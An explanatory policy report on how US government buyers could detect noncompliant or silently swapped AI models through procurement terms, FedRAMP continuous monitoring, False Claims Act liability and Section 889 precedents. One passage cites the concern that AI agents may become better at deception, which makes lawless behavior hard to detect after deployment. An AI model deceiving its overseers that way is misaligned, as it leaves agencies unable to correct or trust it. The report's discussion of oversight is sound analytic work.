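# Government Procurement Screening as an Ongoing Check on AI Model Behavior

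## What a government buyer would have to detect

Procurement is how a government buys goods and services, and procurement screening checks those goods, and the companies that make or sell them, against conditions the government has set. Public bodies now buy a good deal of artificial intelligence, especially large language models (LLMs), which produce text in response to written requests. They have begun to set conditions for these models too, covering which company made the model, which country it comes from, how it behaves, and whether the seller must announce changes to it. A model that breaks any of these conditions is noncompliant.

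A language model can change after the government signs the contract, unlike a truck, which stays the one the inspector examined. The model usually runs on someone else's computers, often inside a product sold under another name (an embedded model), and its operator can replace it overnight without changing what the buyer sees on screen. Whether a purchasing authority could detect a noncompliant model depends on what traces the model leaves and who holds them. Most of the public material on this question comes from the United States, and other countries' purchasing law may work differently.

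### Why purchasing looks like a lever

Procurement screening is attractive partly because it can use an existing process. Public bodies rely mainly on procurement to define what a system must do and to govern its supplier, according to *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026). A buyer doesn't need a statute, as a regulator does, only a contract term that the seller will accept. Large buyers' terms also tend to spread, because suppliers who want the contracts adapt to them. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) draws a parallel with the 510(k) process, in which the maker of a medical device notifies the US Food and Drug Administration before selling it. The parallel fails when a product changes, because a device maker must file again before a change that could significantly affect safety, and no general federal rule puts AI developers under the same duty. Several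 frontier AI bills were before Congress in early December 2026, but none was law.

Procurement screening has limits. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) points out that procurement often moves more slowly than the technology, and that agencies need staff who can test a system before they use it.

The most ambitious version of the idea concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents in high-stakes government roles should be designed to refuse illegal orders. Its main proposal applies at deployment, where an agent would have to reach a minimum score on an evaluation before it could take up the role. The paper lists four activities on which the law might place a duty (developing, possessing, deploying and using an agent), and buying is not among them. A shorter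 essay, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), suggests that Congress could make the requirement a condition of the funds agencies use to procure and operate agents.

O'Keefe and colleagues want agents tested before deployment because they expect that detecting lawless behavior afterward will often be difficult or costly, especially as agents become better at deception, and that legal immunities will blunt suits against the government. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that few participants at a workshop on the proposal contested the premise that liability deters a government's AI agents less than its human ones. These are good reasons to test before deployment. But if the vendor changes the model a month later, the agency is relying on a test result for a model it no longer runs. Repeating the test after every change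 would help but could add delay, and O'Keefe and colleagues already name delay to government adoption as perhaps the most significant objection to testing once.

### One purchase, five contracts

Suppose a federal benefits agency wants a tool that summarizes disability claims and drafts letters to claimants. It signs a three-year contract with a systems integrator, a company that assembles other firms' products into a working system. The integrator is the prime contractor, the company that holds the contract with the government. It buys the software licenses from a reseller, and the reseller has a distribution agreement with the vendor that wrote the tool. The vendor has no model of its own. It pays a cloud host for access to one, and the host offers that model under an agreement with the developer that trained it. (In many real purchases the reseller signs with the government directly and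 is then itself the prime contractor.)

The agency has signed only one of these five contracts. If something goes wrong, it can pursue the integrator, but it generally has no contractual claim against the vendor, the host or the developer, because a contract normally binds only those who enter into it.

When a caseworker presses "summarize", the vendor's server sends a request containing the claim file, a system prompt (standing instructions that the caseworker never sees) and the name of a model. Software at the company hosting the model looks up the name and runs the text through a copy of that model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. The summary then appears under the tool's brand name.

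The reseller handled license keys and knows nothing about the model. The integrator knows what the vendor put in its documentation, and somewhat more if it configured the tool. The vendor knows which model name it requested, and the host knows which weights it loaded. The developer knows how it produced those weights but may not know that a benefits agency is reading the output.

Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. A vendor can therefore run one on rented machines without the host needing to know which model it is, and the developer may have no contract with anyone else in the supply chain.

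Governments try to reach suppliers they have no contract with through flowdown terms, which the prime contractor must also impose on its subcontractors. The General Services Administration (GSA), which sets up contracts that agencies across the federal government use, spent much of 2026 deciding how far down the supply chain such terms should go. Its March draft defined a "service provider" as a firm that provides, operates or licenses an AI system without being a party to the contract, whether or not it is a subcontractor. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft divided the chain into four roles: the developer of the model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that configures it and the provider that delivers the finished product. Prime contractors would have had to work out which of their suppliers filled which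 role.

GSA dropped the four roles from the final clause. Flowdown now depends on whether a subcontractor handles government data, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). In comments summarized in PSC (2026), the Professional Services Council, a contractors' trade association, had called the June version's flowdown unworkable for open-weight developers. That objection seems right, at least where a developer has only posted its weights online and has no customer in the supply chain to sign a contract with.

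### Four kinds of noncompliance

First, the benefits agency's contract might bar a particular company. The best evidence of a breach would be documents such as subcontracts, invoices, the vendor's cloud bills and ownership records. Network logs showing where requests went would also help. Testing the model would not help much, because two companies can serve identical weights and so give similar answers.

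A ban on models from a particular country can fail even when every company in the supply chain is acceptable. An American vendor can download Chinese open weights, train them further on its own data, and sell the derivative model under its own brand. The invoices won't show the model's Chinese origin. Evidence of it is in the weights, the training records, and any output patterns the model may have inherited.

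The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets management policy for federal agencies. Under a 2024 memorandum that OMB has since replaced, agencies could ask for training logs and a description of the training procedure as evidence of a model's authenticity and provenance (Crowell & Moring, *OMB Releases Guidance to Advance Federal AI Acquisition*, 2024). Developers have commercial reasons to guard this material. GSA's June 2026 draft would not have required contractors to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets, which make up much of what an investigator would ask for.

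Behavior outside the agreed standard is different because the output itself is the evidence. The agency can keep the letters that the tool drafts, send it test questions and count the failures. Counting is necessary because a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so one bad letter proves little about the rate of bad letters. The agency also needs a standard to judge the output against, and often there isn't one. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* describes public buyers as leaving suppliers to decide how a system should act. The standard must also be measurable, such as a ceiling on the share of summaries that misstate the date of a claim, rather than a general requirement that "the tool shall be accurate."

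The last kind is an undisclosed change. Failing to disclose the change is a breach even if the new model comes from a permitted company in a permitted country and writes better letters than the old one. The agency therefore has to establish that something changed and that nobody gave the notice the contract required. To detect the change, it needs a baseline record of how the original model answered a fixed set of questions, made at the start because the original may later be gone. In June 2026, GSA asked for comments on whether its clause dealt adequately with changes that could covertly affect outputs or decisions "without changing the contracting entity", as quoted by Crowell & Moring.

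A single act can breach several conditions. If the vendor moves the agency to a cheaper derivative of a barred model without notice, it breaches the conditions on origin and notice, and the letters may also fall below the quality standard.

### Silent swaps

A silent swap is any change to the model behind a product, or to its configuration, that nobody tells the buyer about. These changes differ in who can make them and where they leave a trace.

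| Change | What happens | Who can make it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version name pointed at a new model | The vendor asks for the same name as before, and the name now leads to different weights | Developer or cloud host | Release records |
| Routing between models | Software sends each request to one of several models according to difficulty, price or load | Vendor, host or developer | Request logs, if they record which model answered |
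| Compression | The operator stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less hardware | Host or developer, or a vendor running open weights | Server configuration |
| Further training | More training alters the weights while the name stays | Developer, or a vendor with the right to modify the model | Training records, the weights file |
| Changed system prompt | Somebody edits the standing instructions and leaves the weights alone | Vendor or integrator | The history of the prompt file |
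| Model substitution | The operator serves a different model from the one named in the contract or the bill | Vendor or host | Cloud bills, server configuration |

Most of these changes have legitimate reasons. Developers retire old versions, and hosts compress models because memory is expensive. A vendor that rewrites a system prompt may be fixing a fault the agency reported. A buyer that prohibited every change would soon be paying for an obsolete tool, so it is more sensible to provide for changes in the contract. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which concerns city governments, recommends treating a purchased model as infrastructure that needs versioning, periodic review and agreed triggers for taking it out of service. However, a vendor cutting corners uses the same mechanisms as a vendor doing maintenance, and the two look alike to a caseworker.

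System prompts are especially easy to miss. One added sentence can make the tool refuse a category of question or favor one kind of answer, and a check of the weights would not detect the change. Developers usually leave system prompts out of the model cards and system cards that describe their models, according to *Prompt Governance?* (2026). The vendor's prompt matters most to the benefits agency, and no developer's card could contain it.

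If the host or developer points a version name to a different model without giving notice, the vendor may not know about it either. The vendor's requests still use the same name, so it would need to run its own tests to find out.

### The buyer's means of knowing

The cheapest means is attestation, in which a vendor signs a statement that it meets a requirement. The buyer usually does not check the statement independently. Attestations can form a chain, with the integrator signing for the agency based on what the reseller and the vendor have signed for the integrator. According to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA's final clause lists subcontractors' attestations among the ways a prime contractor demonstrates compliance, alongside flowdown and documented due diligence. In *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, Letson,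 Fuentes and Delmare (2026) warned that, under the earlier draft, attestation relies heavily on third parties' statements being accurate and complete. In the invented purchase, the reseller could sign in good faith while knowing nothing about the model.

Documents are stronger evidence because they were usually produced for another purpose. A cloud host sends bills to get paid, for example, and a bill may name the model. An auditor's inspection of the vendor's configuration or the weights on the server is stronger still. *The urban right to AI* recommends that contracts secure access to documentation, evaluation protocols and system logs, and, where feasible, to model interfaces and data pipelines for independent review. Without such a term, the agency has no obvious right to enter the host's systems. Even with one, an inspection covers only the day it takes place.

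Testing needs less cooperation from the vendor. The agency sends questions through the ordinary interface, and statistical tests can estimate whether the answers came from the same model as last year's. Will reports that GSA's final clause reserves a right to run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness and safety. Letson and colleagues note that the June draft would also have let GSA keep its test questions secret. Secrecy matters because a vendor that knows the questions can prepare for them, or send them to a better model than the one that serves the caseworkers.

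Usage records cover ordinary work, which testing does not. For each request, a log can show the time, the model name returned and the amount of text the host billed for. But the vendor's or host's software writes the log, so a dishonest operator can make it show the expected model name. Privacy rules also limit what the log contains. The June draft called for audit logs that track processing without capturing government data. Such a log would show that the tool handled a claim on a given afternoon, but not what it wrote. An agency that wants to compare outputs over time would have to store its own copies.

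The remaining source of evidence is whistleblowers. An engineer who edited the configuration file knows immediately what a testing program might need months to establish, and can often explain the reason for the change. Agencies cannot schedule this kind of evidence, but the law encourages it to some extent.

### Liability for a false attestation

The main statute is the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 against suppliers who were cheating the Union army. A company is liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for federal money, causes someone else to submit one, or makes a false statement that is material to one. The vendor in the hypothetical purchase has no contract with the agency, but it can still be liable if its false attestation leads the integrator to submit a false bill.

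Suppose the model accounts for $100,000 of each monthly invoice, and for ten months the vendor secretly serves one worth $60,000. Damages are commonly measured as the value promised minus the value delivered, which here is $400,000. The False Claims Act triples that to $1.2 million and adds a penalty of more than $10,000 for each false claim, in this case each of the ten invoices. A private person with inside knowledge can sue on the government's behalf and generally keeps between 15 and 30 percent of what it recovers, which gives an engineer who has the configuration file a reason to come forward.

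Two requirements limit liability, and the first is knowledge. The statute counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge, and in 2023 the Supreme Court held, in a case against the grocery chain SuperValu, that the test is what the company itself believed. If a vendor unknowingly signed a false statement because its host repointed a version name without telling it, the vendor is probably not liable. It is in a much worse position if it suspected the change and deliberately didn't ask.

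The falsehood must also be material, meaning that it could influence the decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government pays a claim in full despite knowing of the violation, this is very strong evidence that the violation was not material. An agency that discovers a silent swap and keeps paying therefore weakens its own case over any later swap.

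The False Statements Act is a criminal law with a maximum sentence, in most cases, of five years in prison. Prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that somebody knowingly and willfully made a materially false statement in a matter within federal jurisdiction. They do not have to prove that anyone paid any money, so the act also covers an attestation that a bidder signs before the agency pays for anything.

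## FedRAMP and the continuous monitoring of cloud services

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves cloud services for US federal agencies. A cloud service runs on its provider's computers and reaches customers over the internet, as do most language models that agencies buy. OMB set up the program in 2011, GSA runs it, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. After approving a service, the government keeps receiving reports and the results of checks on it, which is called continuous monitoring.

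A provider goes through FedRAMP approval once, and many agencies then rely on the same file, though each agency signs its own authorization to operate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, reported in *Cloud Security* (2024) that authorizations at 24 large agencies rose by about 60 percent between July 2019 and April 2023. Some agencies also told GAO that they were using cloud services without FedRAMP authorization, and FedRAMP's monitoring cannot find problems in services that never entered the program.

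### What approval covers

FedRAMP examines security, meaning whether a service keeps government data confidential, intact and available. Its 2024 draft on generative AI, the *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework*, states that authorization "does not certify the nature or quality of the functionality" and leaves that judgment to agencies. The final version kept this division, according to IoT World Today, and referred to model cards that would describe a model's training data, uses and limitations. The framework was based on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

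In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) opened a fast track for AI chat services. To qualify, a service had to offer features such as single sign-on and access control, guarantee that customer data would stay separate, and have demand from at least five large agencies. None of the criteria concerned which model the service used or how that model behaved.

The benefits agency therefore learns little from a FedRAMP certificate about whether its claims tool contains a barred company's model or Chinese weights, or whether the tool writes poor letters. The program's rules on changes are more useful because they require a provider to tell its customers about some of the changes it makes.

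### Two sets of rules at once

In late 2026 FedRAMP is partway through replacing its rules. A service holds one of two types of certification. Rev5, the older type, relies mainly on documented plans, and 20x relies mainly on measured results. Certifications also have classes, from A (the least assurance) to D (the most). FedRAMP launched its Consolidated Rules for 2026 on June 24, and they become mandatory for services that already hold a certification in stages:

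| Rules | Existing 20x services | Existing Rev5 services |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and repairing flaws | December 7, 2026; grace period to March 7, 2027 | Same dates |
| System boundary | January 1, 2027; grace period to the first independent assessment after that | Same dates |
| Notice of changes | January 1, 2027; grace period to the first independent assessment after that | January 1, 2027; grace period to June 1, 2027 |
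| Quarterly reports | January 1, 2027; grace period to the first independent assessment after that | April 2, 2027; grace period to October 1, 2027 |

Providers could adopt all of these early, from July 4, 2026, so in early December an agency may have one cloud service that still follows the older monthly routine and another that follows the new one.

### The monitoring cycle

Suppose the vendor of the claims tool has a Class C certification for it. The vendor first decides where to draw the system boundary, which determines what FedRAMP will examine, and documents that decision. Under FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), the boundary must include everything likely to handle federal customer data or affect its security. For the claims tool, that means at least the web server, the database and the vendor's own procedures.

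If the model runs on a cloud host's machines that are not entirely inside the boundary, it counts as a third-party resource. The vendor must then document how it uses and configures the resource, why the resource is needed, and how it limits possible harm to federal data. This documentation does not have to include the model's developer, version or country of origin.

The next item is an inventory of components, such as servers and software. FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Overview* describes the older process, which requires an updated inventory at least every month. That description does not require providers to list each model version separately.

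The provider then looks for flaws with a vulnerability scanner, a program that compares the software on a machine with a catalog of known flaws and checks for unsafe settings. Most Rev5 providers have run these scans monthly. FedRAMP (2026) called monthly scanning insufficient in June, after the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered federal agencies to prioritize repairs by risk. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) recommends that a Class C provider run checks every three days on samples of similar machines, every 14 days on components likely to drift from their approved state, and every month on everything else.

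The provider records flaws it has found but not yet repaired in a list called the plan of action and milestones. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What You Need to Know About FedRAMP Continuous Monitoring* gives the older repair deadlines as 30 days for a high-risk flaw, 90 for a moderate one and 180 for a low one. The new timeframes depend on how badly a flaw could hurt agencies, whether an attacker could probably exploit it, and whether it can be reached from the internet. A Class C provider should reduce the risk from the most serious flaws within two days and from the least serious within 192. In Class D the shortest timeframe is 12 hours. These timeframes are recommendations, and a provider may leave a flaw in place, but for services above Class A it must disclose that decision in the new quarterly report.

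An independent assessor tests the service once a year. The assessor is usually a firm that FedRAMP recognizes and the provider hires. Under the older process, if the provider ran its own scans, the assessor had to watch the scans or verify the results another way. FedRAMP now expects the assessor to examine every rule that applies to the service, which should include the rules on notice of changes. An assessor could therefore discover that a vendor replaced a model without giving notice, though perhaps not until months after the change.

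### Automated evidence under 20x

FedRAMP 20x is meant to replace much of the paperwork with automatically collected evidence from running systems. Under 20x, Class C providers must verify the state of their machines every three days, and Class B providers every seven. Rev5 providers in Classes C and D need to do so only monthly.

This kind of evidence could in principle reveal a model swap. A fingerprint is a short value calculated from a file, and any change to a file of model weights, including compression, produces a different one. If the vendor recorded the fingerprint of the approved weights and its servers recalculated it every three days, a mismatch would show that somebody had loaded different weights. Existing rules could accommodate such a check, because FedRAMP (2026) defines "drift" as a departure from the intended and assessed state of a system, which includes changes to deployed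 software. But FedRAMP's rules on boundaries, flaws and changes do not require one.

Better automation also wouldn't fix the check's reliance on the provider to define the intended state. The check would detect a model swap by a rogue engineer, but if management ordered the swap, staff would probably update the recorded fingerprint at the same time. A vendor that accesses the model through another company's service has no weights file to fingerprint.

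FedRAMP also defines "deterministic telemetry" as factual, reproducible data taken directly from a system, excluding probabilistic inferences. Under that definition, a statistical test that infers from a few thousand answers that the model has probably changed would not qualify as a record of the system's state, even if it were the only evidence the agency could gather without the vendor's help.

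### Who reads the reports

Under the older process, the monthly package goes to each agency's authorizing official, who accepts the risk for the agency. That official's team reviews the list of flaws and the annual assessment results, and decides on requests for exceptions and significant changes. FedRAMP's office mainly makes the files available.

FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) replaces the monthly package with a quarterly report. The report summarizes changes to the certification file, changes planned for the next three months, and security incidents (or an attestation that there were none). Agencies must review each report. Providers hold quarterly meetings, where they choose which parts of the report to discuss, and must share an anonymized summary of the questions agencies asked. If one agency asked which model was running, the others might therefore learn the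 answer too.

Agencies do not always do this reading. In 2026 GAO examined selected cloud systems at the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the Small Business Administration (SBA), and made 12 recommendations. One was that State fully implement continuous monitoring on one platform, which includes reviewing the monitoring documents. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* says all three agencies received similar advice about reviewing providers' documents and audit logs. VA agreed with the recommendations, State neither agreed nor disagreed, and SBA did not comment. GAO examined too few systems to show how common the problem is, but a notice about a new model would arrive with these same documents, and an agency that does not review them could miss it.

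Agencies also face some pressure not to ask for more. In a May 2026 preview of the flaw rules, FedRAMP told them not to request additional information on vulnerabilities unless the agency's head or a delegate found a demonstrable need. The law presumes that FedRAMP's assessment is adequate, which spares providers from answering the same questions for dozens of customers. An agency could still use its own contract to require the model's name, as GSA has tried to do with notice of model changes.

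### How FedRAMP handles changes

FedRAMP regulates only significant changes, meaning those "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". Until recently, most of these needed approval in advance. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, now a legacy page, describes the process. The provider met the agency's authorizing official and supplied an analysis of the security impact, and an assessor drew up a test plan. Once the official approved the change, the provider made it and the assessor tested the result. The official could then require the provider to fix problems or restore the previous version.

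The newer process mostly replaces permission with notice. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* describes the aim as letting providers make most significant changes without advance government approval. FedRAMP (2026) said in February that it wanted a majority of Rev5 providers to adopt the process by the end of the year, so that agencies could get new capabilities without undue delay. The current rules, in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), have four categories:

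| Category | What it covers | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Regular maintenance and fixes | No notice |
| Adaptive | Occasional changes without risks that need deep assessment | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Changes with potential risks that need deep assessment | Give notice 30 and 10 business days before starting, within 5 after finishing, and within 5 after verifying the result |
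| Certification class change | Changes likely to move the whole service to another class | Undergo a new assessment |

The provider chooses the category and must keep records of how it decided, but it only has to show them to FedRAMP, on request. A notice describes the change, the reason for it and its effect on customers, and names the person who approved it. The provider must keep 12 months of notices available, in one format for people and another for software. An agency with many cloud services could search the notices automatically for mentions of AI models.

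In an emergency, a provider may make even a transformative change first and submit the paperwork afterward. A developer might need this exception to withdraw a dangerous model overnight. FedRAMP can also put a provider on a corrective action plan and require advance approval for changes, which seems a fitting response to a vendor caught replacing models without notice.

### Replacing the model behind an approved chatbot

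FedRAMP's examples of adaptive changes include "adding models to existing approved AI services", as long as federal customer data doesn't reach any new service. An AI capability that affects the data in a different way, such as through a new third-party service, is transformative. FedRAMP gives no example of *replacing* a model. In the table below, only the first row comes directly from FedRAMP's list, and the other rows are inferences from the closest examples.

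| Change | Closest FedRAMP example | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| The provider adds a model, and no new service receives federal data | The same case | Adaptive |
| The provider replaces its old model with a newer one on the same machines | Swapping a component for a similar one | Adaptive |
| The vendor moves agency text to a different company's model service | Replacing a critical third-party service | Transformative |
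| The developer fixes faults and keeps the model's name | Normal fixes in a regular development cycle | Routine, if it happens regularly |
| The operator compresses the model to save memory | Tuning performance settings | Routine, arguably |
| The vendor edits the system prompt | Normal fixes and improvements | Routine, or not significant at all |

The categories depend on how a change affects the data, which is reasonable for a security program but leads to odd results for a purchasing authority. Suppose the claims vendor's cloud host offers both an American model and a Chinese open-weight model on the same machines. If the vendor switches from the American model to the Chinese one, the claim files still go to the same host. The switch seems to count as adaptive at most, even though it would breach a contract that bars Chinese models. The agency might hear about it two weeks later, in a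 notice that need not mention where the model came from.

A vendor could also split a model replacement into two smaller changes. For example, in January it adds a second model, sends an adaptive notice and keeps the old model as the default. In March it routes all requests to the new model and classifies the routing as a performance setting, which needs no notice. Each step on its own has some support in FedRAMP's examples. An assessor could object that moving every user to a different model is not routine, but the rules do not settle the point.

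A provider's notice of a change may not reach the right buyer. The provider must notify FedRAMP and the agencies that use its service. FedRAMP says providers should usually tell other cloud companies too, but does not require it. So if a cloud host changes a model, a vendor whose claims tool runs on that model may not be told, and the benefits agency that bought the tool from the vendor may not be on the host's customer list.

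An ordinary scan would probably miss the swap, because scanners check for outdated software and open ports and can't easily distinguish one set of weights from another. FedRAMP's new, broader definition of a vulnerability includes out-of-date statements in the provider's security record. If that record names the model, a swap makes it wrong, and the provider must detect and correct the error. If the record describes only "a large language model", it remains accurate after a swap.

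The boundary does not let a provider leave a model that reads claim files out of the documentation altogether, even when another company runs it, because the model handles federal customer data. But FedRAMP excludes software delivered for installation on agency systems, so nobody would send FedRAMP notices about a model that an agency downloads and runs on its own servers.

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public on July 9, 2026, and federal customers had access a day later under the company's existing certification, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). That timing is consistent with an adaptive change. If OpenAI had treated the release as transformative, the current timetable would have required the first notice in late May. The category is still a guess, because the article relies on a company spokesperson and an unnamed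 source and does not include a change notice.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* offers government customers all the "flagship" GPT models available to commercial customers through its API. The certification covers the service as a whole, and the models in it change. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models* gives more detail, listing the FedRAMP status of individual models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting access to them. In June 2026, Amazon announced approvals at the High level for OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models. Disclosure by model is therefore practical for at least one very large host. An agency could check the vendor's stated model against Amazon's list, though the list cannot show which model the vendor's software requested.

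### Cost and delay

Nobody has good figures for what this costs. GAO's 2024 review found that estimates from providers and agencies ran "anywhere from tens of thousands to millions of dollars", according to FedScoop's *Agency FedRAMP usage increased but challenges persist, watchdog finds*. GAO called the actual costs unclear and warned that OMB might lack the information it needed to reduce them. FedRAMP later proposed that providers report what they spend on independent assessments, according to Mondaq. Those reports would help measure vendors' costs but would leave out the time that agency staff spend reading.

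The move to quarterly reports should lighten that work. An agency with 40 cloud services would receive 160 routine reports a year instead of 480 monthly packages. But an agency that relies on the routine reports may wait up to three months to learn of a change, which makes the separate change notices more important.

Approval has become faster for favored AI products. The 2025 fast track required a provider to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance. OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the fast-track list, and in August 2025 the company planned to finish the Low level by early November. The service received authorization at the more demanding Moderate level in April 2026, about eight months after joining the list.

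Delays to later changes could matter more for language models, because developers replace them so often. OpenAI was offering agencies GPT-5.5 when it announced the Moderate authorization, and GPT-5.6 followed in July. Thirty business days is six weeks, roughly half the time between the two events. Under the older process, an agency could have tested a new model before accepting it, but a provider facing that wait had a strong reason to call the change routine. A notice sent afterward burdens the provider much less, so more providers may report honestly. For an agency that mainly wants to know whether the model has changed, more honest reporting could be worth losing the chance to test the model first.

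### Microsoft's engineers in China

The Defense Department accepts FedRAMP's work as a starting point and adds requirements for more sensitive data. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the department's cloud systems. To meet the department's restrictions on who could access those systems, Microsoft used "digital escorts", workers in the United States with security clearances who entered commands on behalf of the engineers abroad. Many escorts lacked the technical skill to tell whether a command was harmful.

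ProPublica later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the department in February 2025. The plan explained that escorts would accompany personnel who had not passed government screening, but it didn't mention China or the foreign engineers who made the escorts necessary. Microsoft maintained that it had told the government about the arrangement, but former officials told ProPublica that they had never heard of it.

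Reporters and their sources revealed the practice after years of assessments. Microsoft stopped using China-based teams for this work within days of the first article. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern to the company, an outside audit at Microsoft's expense and a separate investigation. The Defense Department then barred its cloud vendors from using personnel in adversary countries, and Congress wrote a similar ban into the annual defense policy law that December.

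An assessor who compared the plan with Microsoft's practice could have found escorts at work, as the plan described. The same thing could happen with an embedded model. A vendor might accurately describe its encryption and access controls for "a third-party language model" without naming the model, and the assessor could confirm the whole description. To prevent this, the form has to require the fact that the buyer cares about, and FedRAMP's list for third-party resources still doesn't.

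### The indictment over a platform's FedRAMP security

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against a former senior manager at a government contractor. The case covers events between March 2020 and November 2021 involving a cloud platform that the Army and other agencies used. According to the indictment, the manager said the platform met FedRAMP's High requirements and the Defense Department's additional ones, despite repeated warnings that it lacked necessary controls on access, logging and monitoring.

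In this case, prosecutors allege that the paperwork was false. They also accuse the manager of hiding defects from the independent assessors and telling colleagues to conceal the system's true condition during tests and demonstrations. The charges are wire fraud, major government fraud and obstruction of a federal audit. The indictment does not establish that these allegations are true.

Accenture, the manager's former employer, has said that it reported the matter to the government after an internal review. If so, the company's own review found the problem, rather than the annual assessment. The Justice Department then investigated, and the indictment came about four years after the alleged conduct ended. By then an agency would probably have renewed or replaced the service, and a language model from 2021 would have been obsolete for years.

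The alleged deception of the assessors is the part most relevant to AI models, because a vendor could likewise run the approved model only while the assessor was watching. Readings from the live system every three days would be harder to fake than an annual demonstration. The vendor's engineers would still write the software that takes the readings, so the agency would need someone outside the company to check where the data came from.

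## The bans on Huawei, Hikvision and other telecom equipment

FedRAMP's forms do not require a provider to name the company that made a component, but Section 889 of the 2019 National Defense Authorization Act requires a similar disclosure for telecommunications and video equipment. It names five Chinese companies, and anyone who wants to sell to the federal government must state whether those companies' equipment is in the goods on offer or in the seller's own systems. Journalists, auditors and prosecutors have since found a fair number of violations. Their methods matter here because a Chinese camera with an American logo poses much the same problem as an AI model embedded in another company's product.

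### What Section 889 prohibits

Huawei and ZTE make equipment for telephone networks, Hytera makes two-way radios, and Hikvision and Dahua make surveillance cameras. The ban also covers their subsidiaries and affiliates. For Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua, it applies to equipment used for public safety, the security of government facilities, the surveillance of critical infrastructure or other national security purposes.

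Since August 13, 2019, Part A has barred agencies from buying equipment or services that contain covered equipment as a "substantial or essential component" or as critical technology. Federal purchasing rules define such a component as one the product needs to work properly. The language model in the benefits agency's claims tool would easily meet that definition, because the tool cannot summarize anything without it.

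Part B followed a year later and restricts what contractors use. An agency may not sign a contract with a company that uses the equipment as an essential part of any system, even if the system has nothing to do with government work. An integrator with Hikvision cameras in its warehouse could therefore be barred from federal contracts, even if no federal employee ever visits the warehouse. A similar rule for AI would stop the integrator from using a banned model to sort job applications.

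Part A extends to all subcontractors, but Part B does not. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2020), the interim rule for Part B, explains that the statute concerns companies with which an agency "enters into a contract", and an agency signs only with the prime contractor. In the claims-tool purchase, Part B would cover the integrator's own systems but not those of the vendor, the host or the developer. Neither part has a minimum purchase size, but both have exceptions, mainly for services that connect to another company's network, such as roaming, and for equipment that cannot redirect user traffic or make its contents visible.

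### The reasonable inquiry

A bidder makes a representation, which is a formal attestation to the government. The bidder states whether it will provide covered equipment (Part A) and whether it uses any (Part B), and must give details if either answer is yes.

Before answering the Part B question, the company must make a reasonable inquiry, which the rule defines as one "designed to uncover any information in the entity's possession" about who produced or provided the equipment. The company mainly searches documents and other records. The inquiry need not include an internal or external audit, so the company does not have to take equipment apart.

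The effectiveness of this standard depends on what records the company already has. The vendor of the claims tool has cloud bills that name a model, so a search of its records would probably turn up a banned one. The reseller's invoices show only the tool's brand name, so it could search all its records, find nothing and sign truthfully.

A contractor that discovers covered equipment during the contract, or hears of it from any source, must report it within one business day. It then has ten business days to explain what it has done about the problem. The agencies that wrote the rule guessed that 5 percent of companies with federal contracts, or 5,140, would each file about five such reports a year. The deadline starts only when the contractor learns of the equipment, so a company that searches no further than it must will have less to report. The False Claims Act limits this strategy because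 it counts deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

### Cameras sold under other brands

In July 2021, The Intercept and IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, reported that the Air Force, the Army, the Navy, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Office of the Secretary of Defense had bought camera systems under various brand names (The Intercept, 2021). They found the purchases in public records, and IPVM determined that Dahua or Hikvision had made the hardware.

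IPVM mostly compared the products' appearance with that of models that Dahua and Hikvision sold under their own names. An Amcrest video recorder that the Army bought in September 2020 had a different front panel from its Dahua counterpart, but the side vents and rear ports were identical, and the software was nearly the same apart from its colors. A Lorex camera that the Air Force bought in May 2020 matched a Dahua model down to the placement of the screws. Dahua had bought Lorex in 2018. IPVM also partly dismantled a Honeywell camera on sale in GSA's online shop and found a processor labeled as Huawei's. According to IPVM, the ban covers any camera with a chip from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip business, whatever the camera's brand.

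The Army had used its recorder to store footage of fish at a project near Walla Walla, Washington. That may not count as a national security purpose, but the Army did not make that argument. It told The Intercept that it relies on vendors' attestations, and that its buyers had checked that neither Amcrest nor the reseller was on the list of prohibited companies. The reseller said it had trusted the manufacturer's product information, "as is industry standard". An Amcrest representative readily confirmed to the reporters that the company's products did not comply with the ban, so emailing the manufacturer would probably have prevented the purchase.

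During the reporting, a federal vendor mistook IPVM for a camera dealer and asked it to supply four Hikvision cameras for the US embassy in Venezuela.

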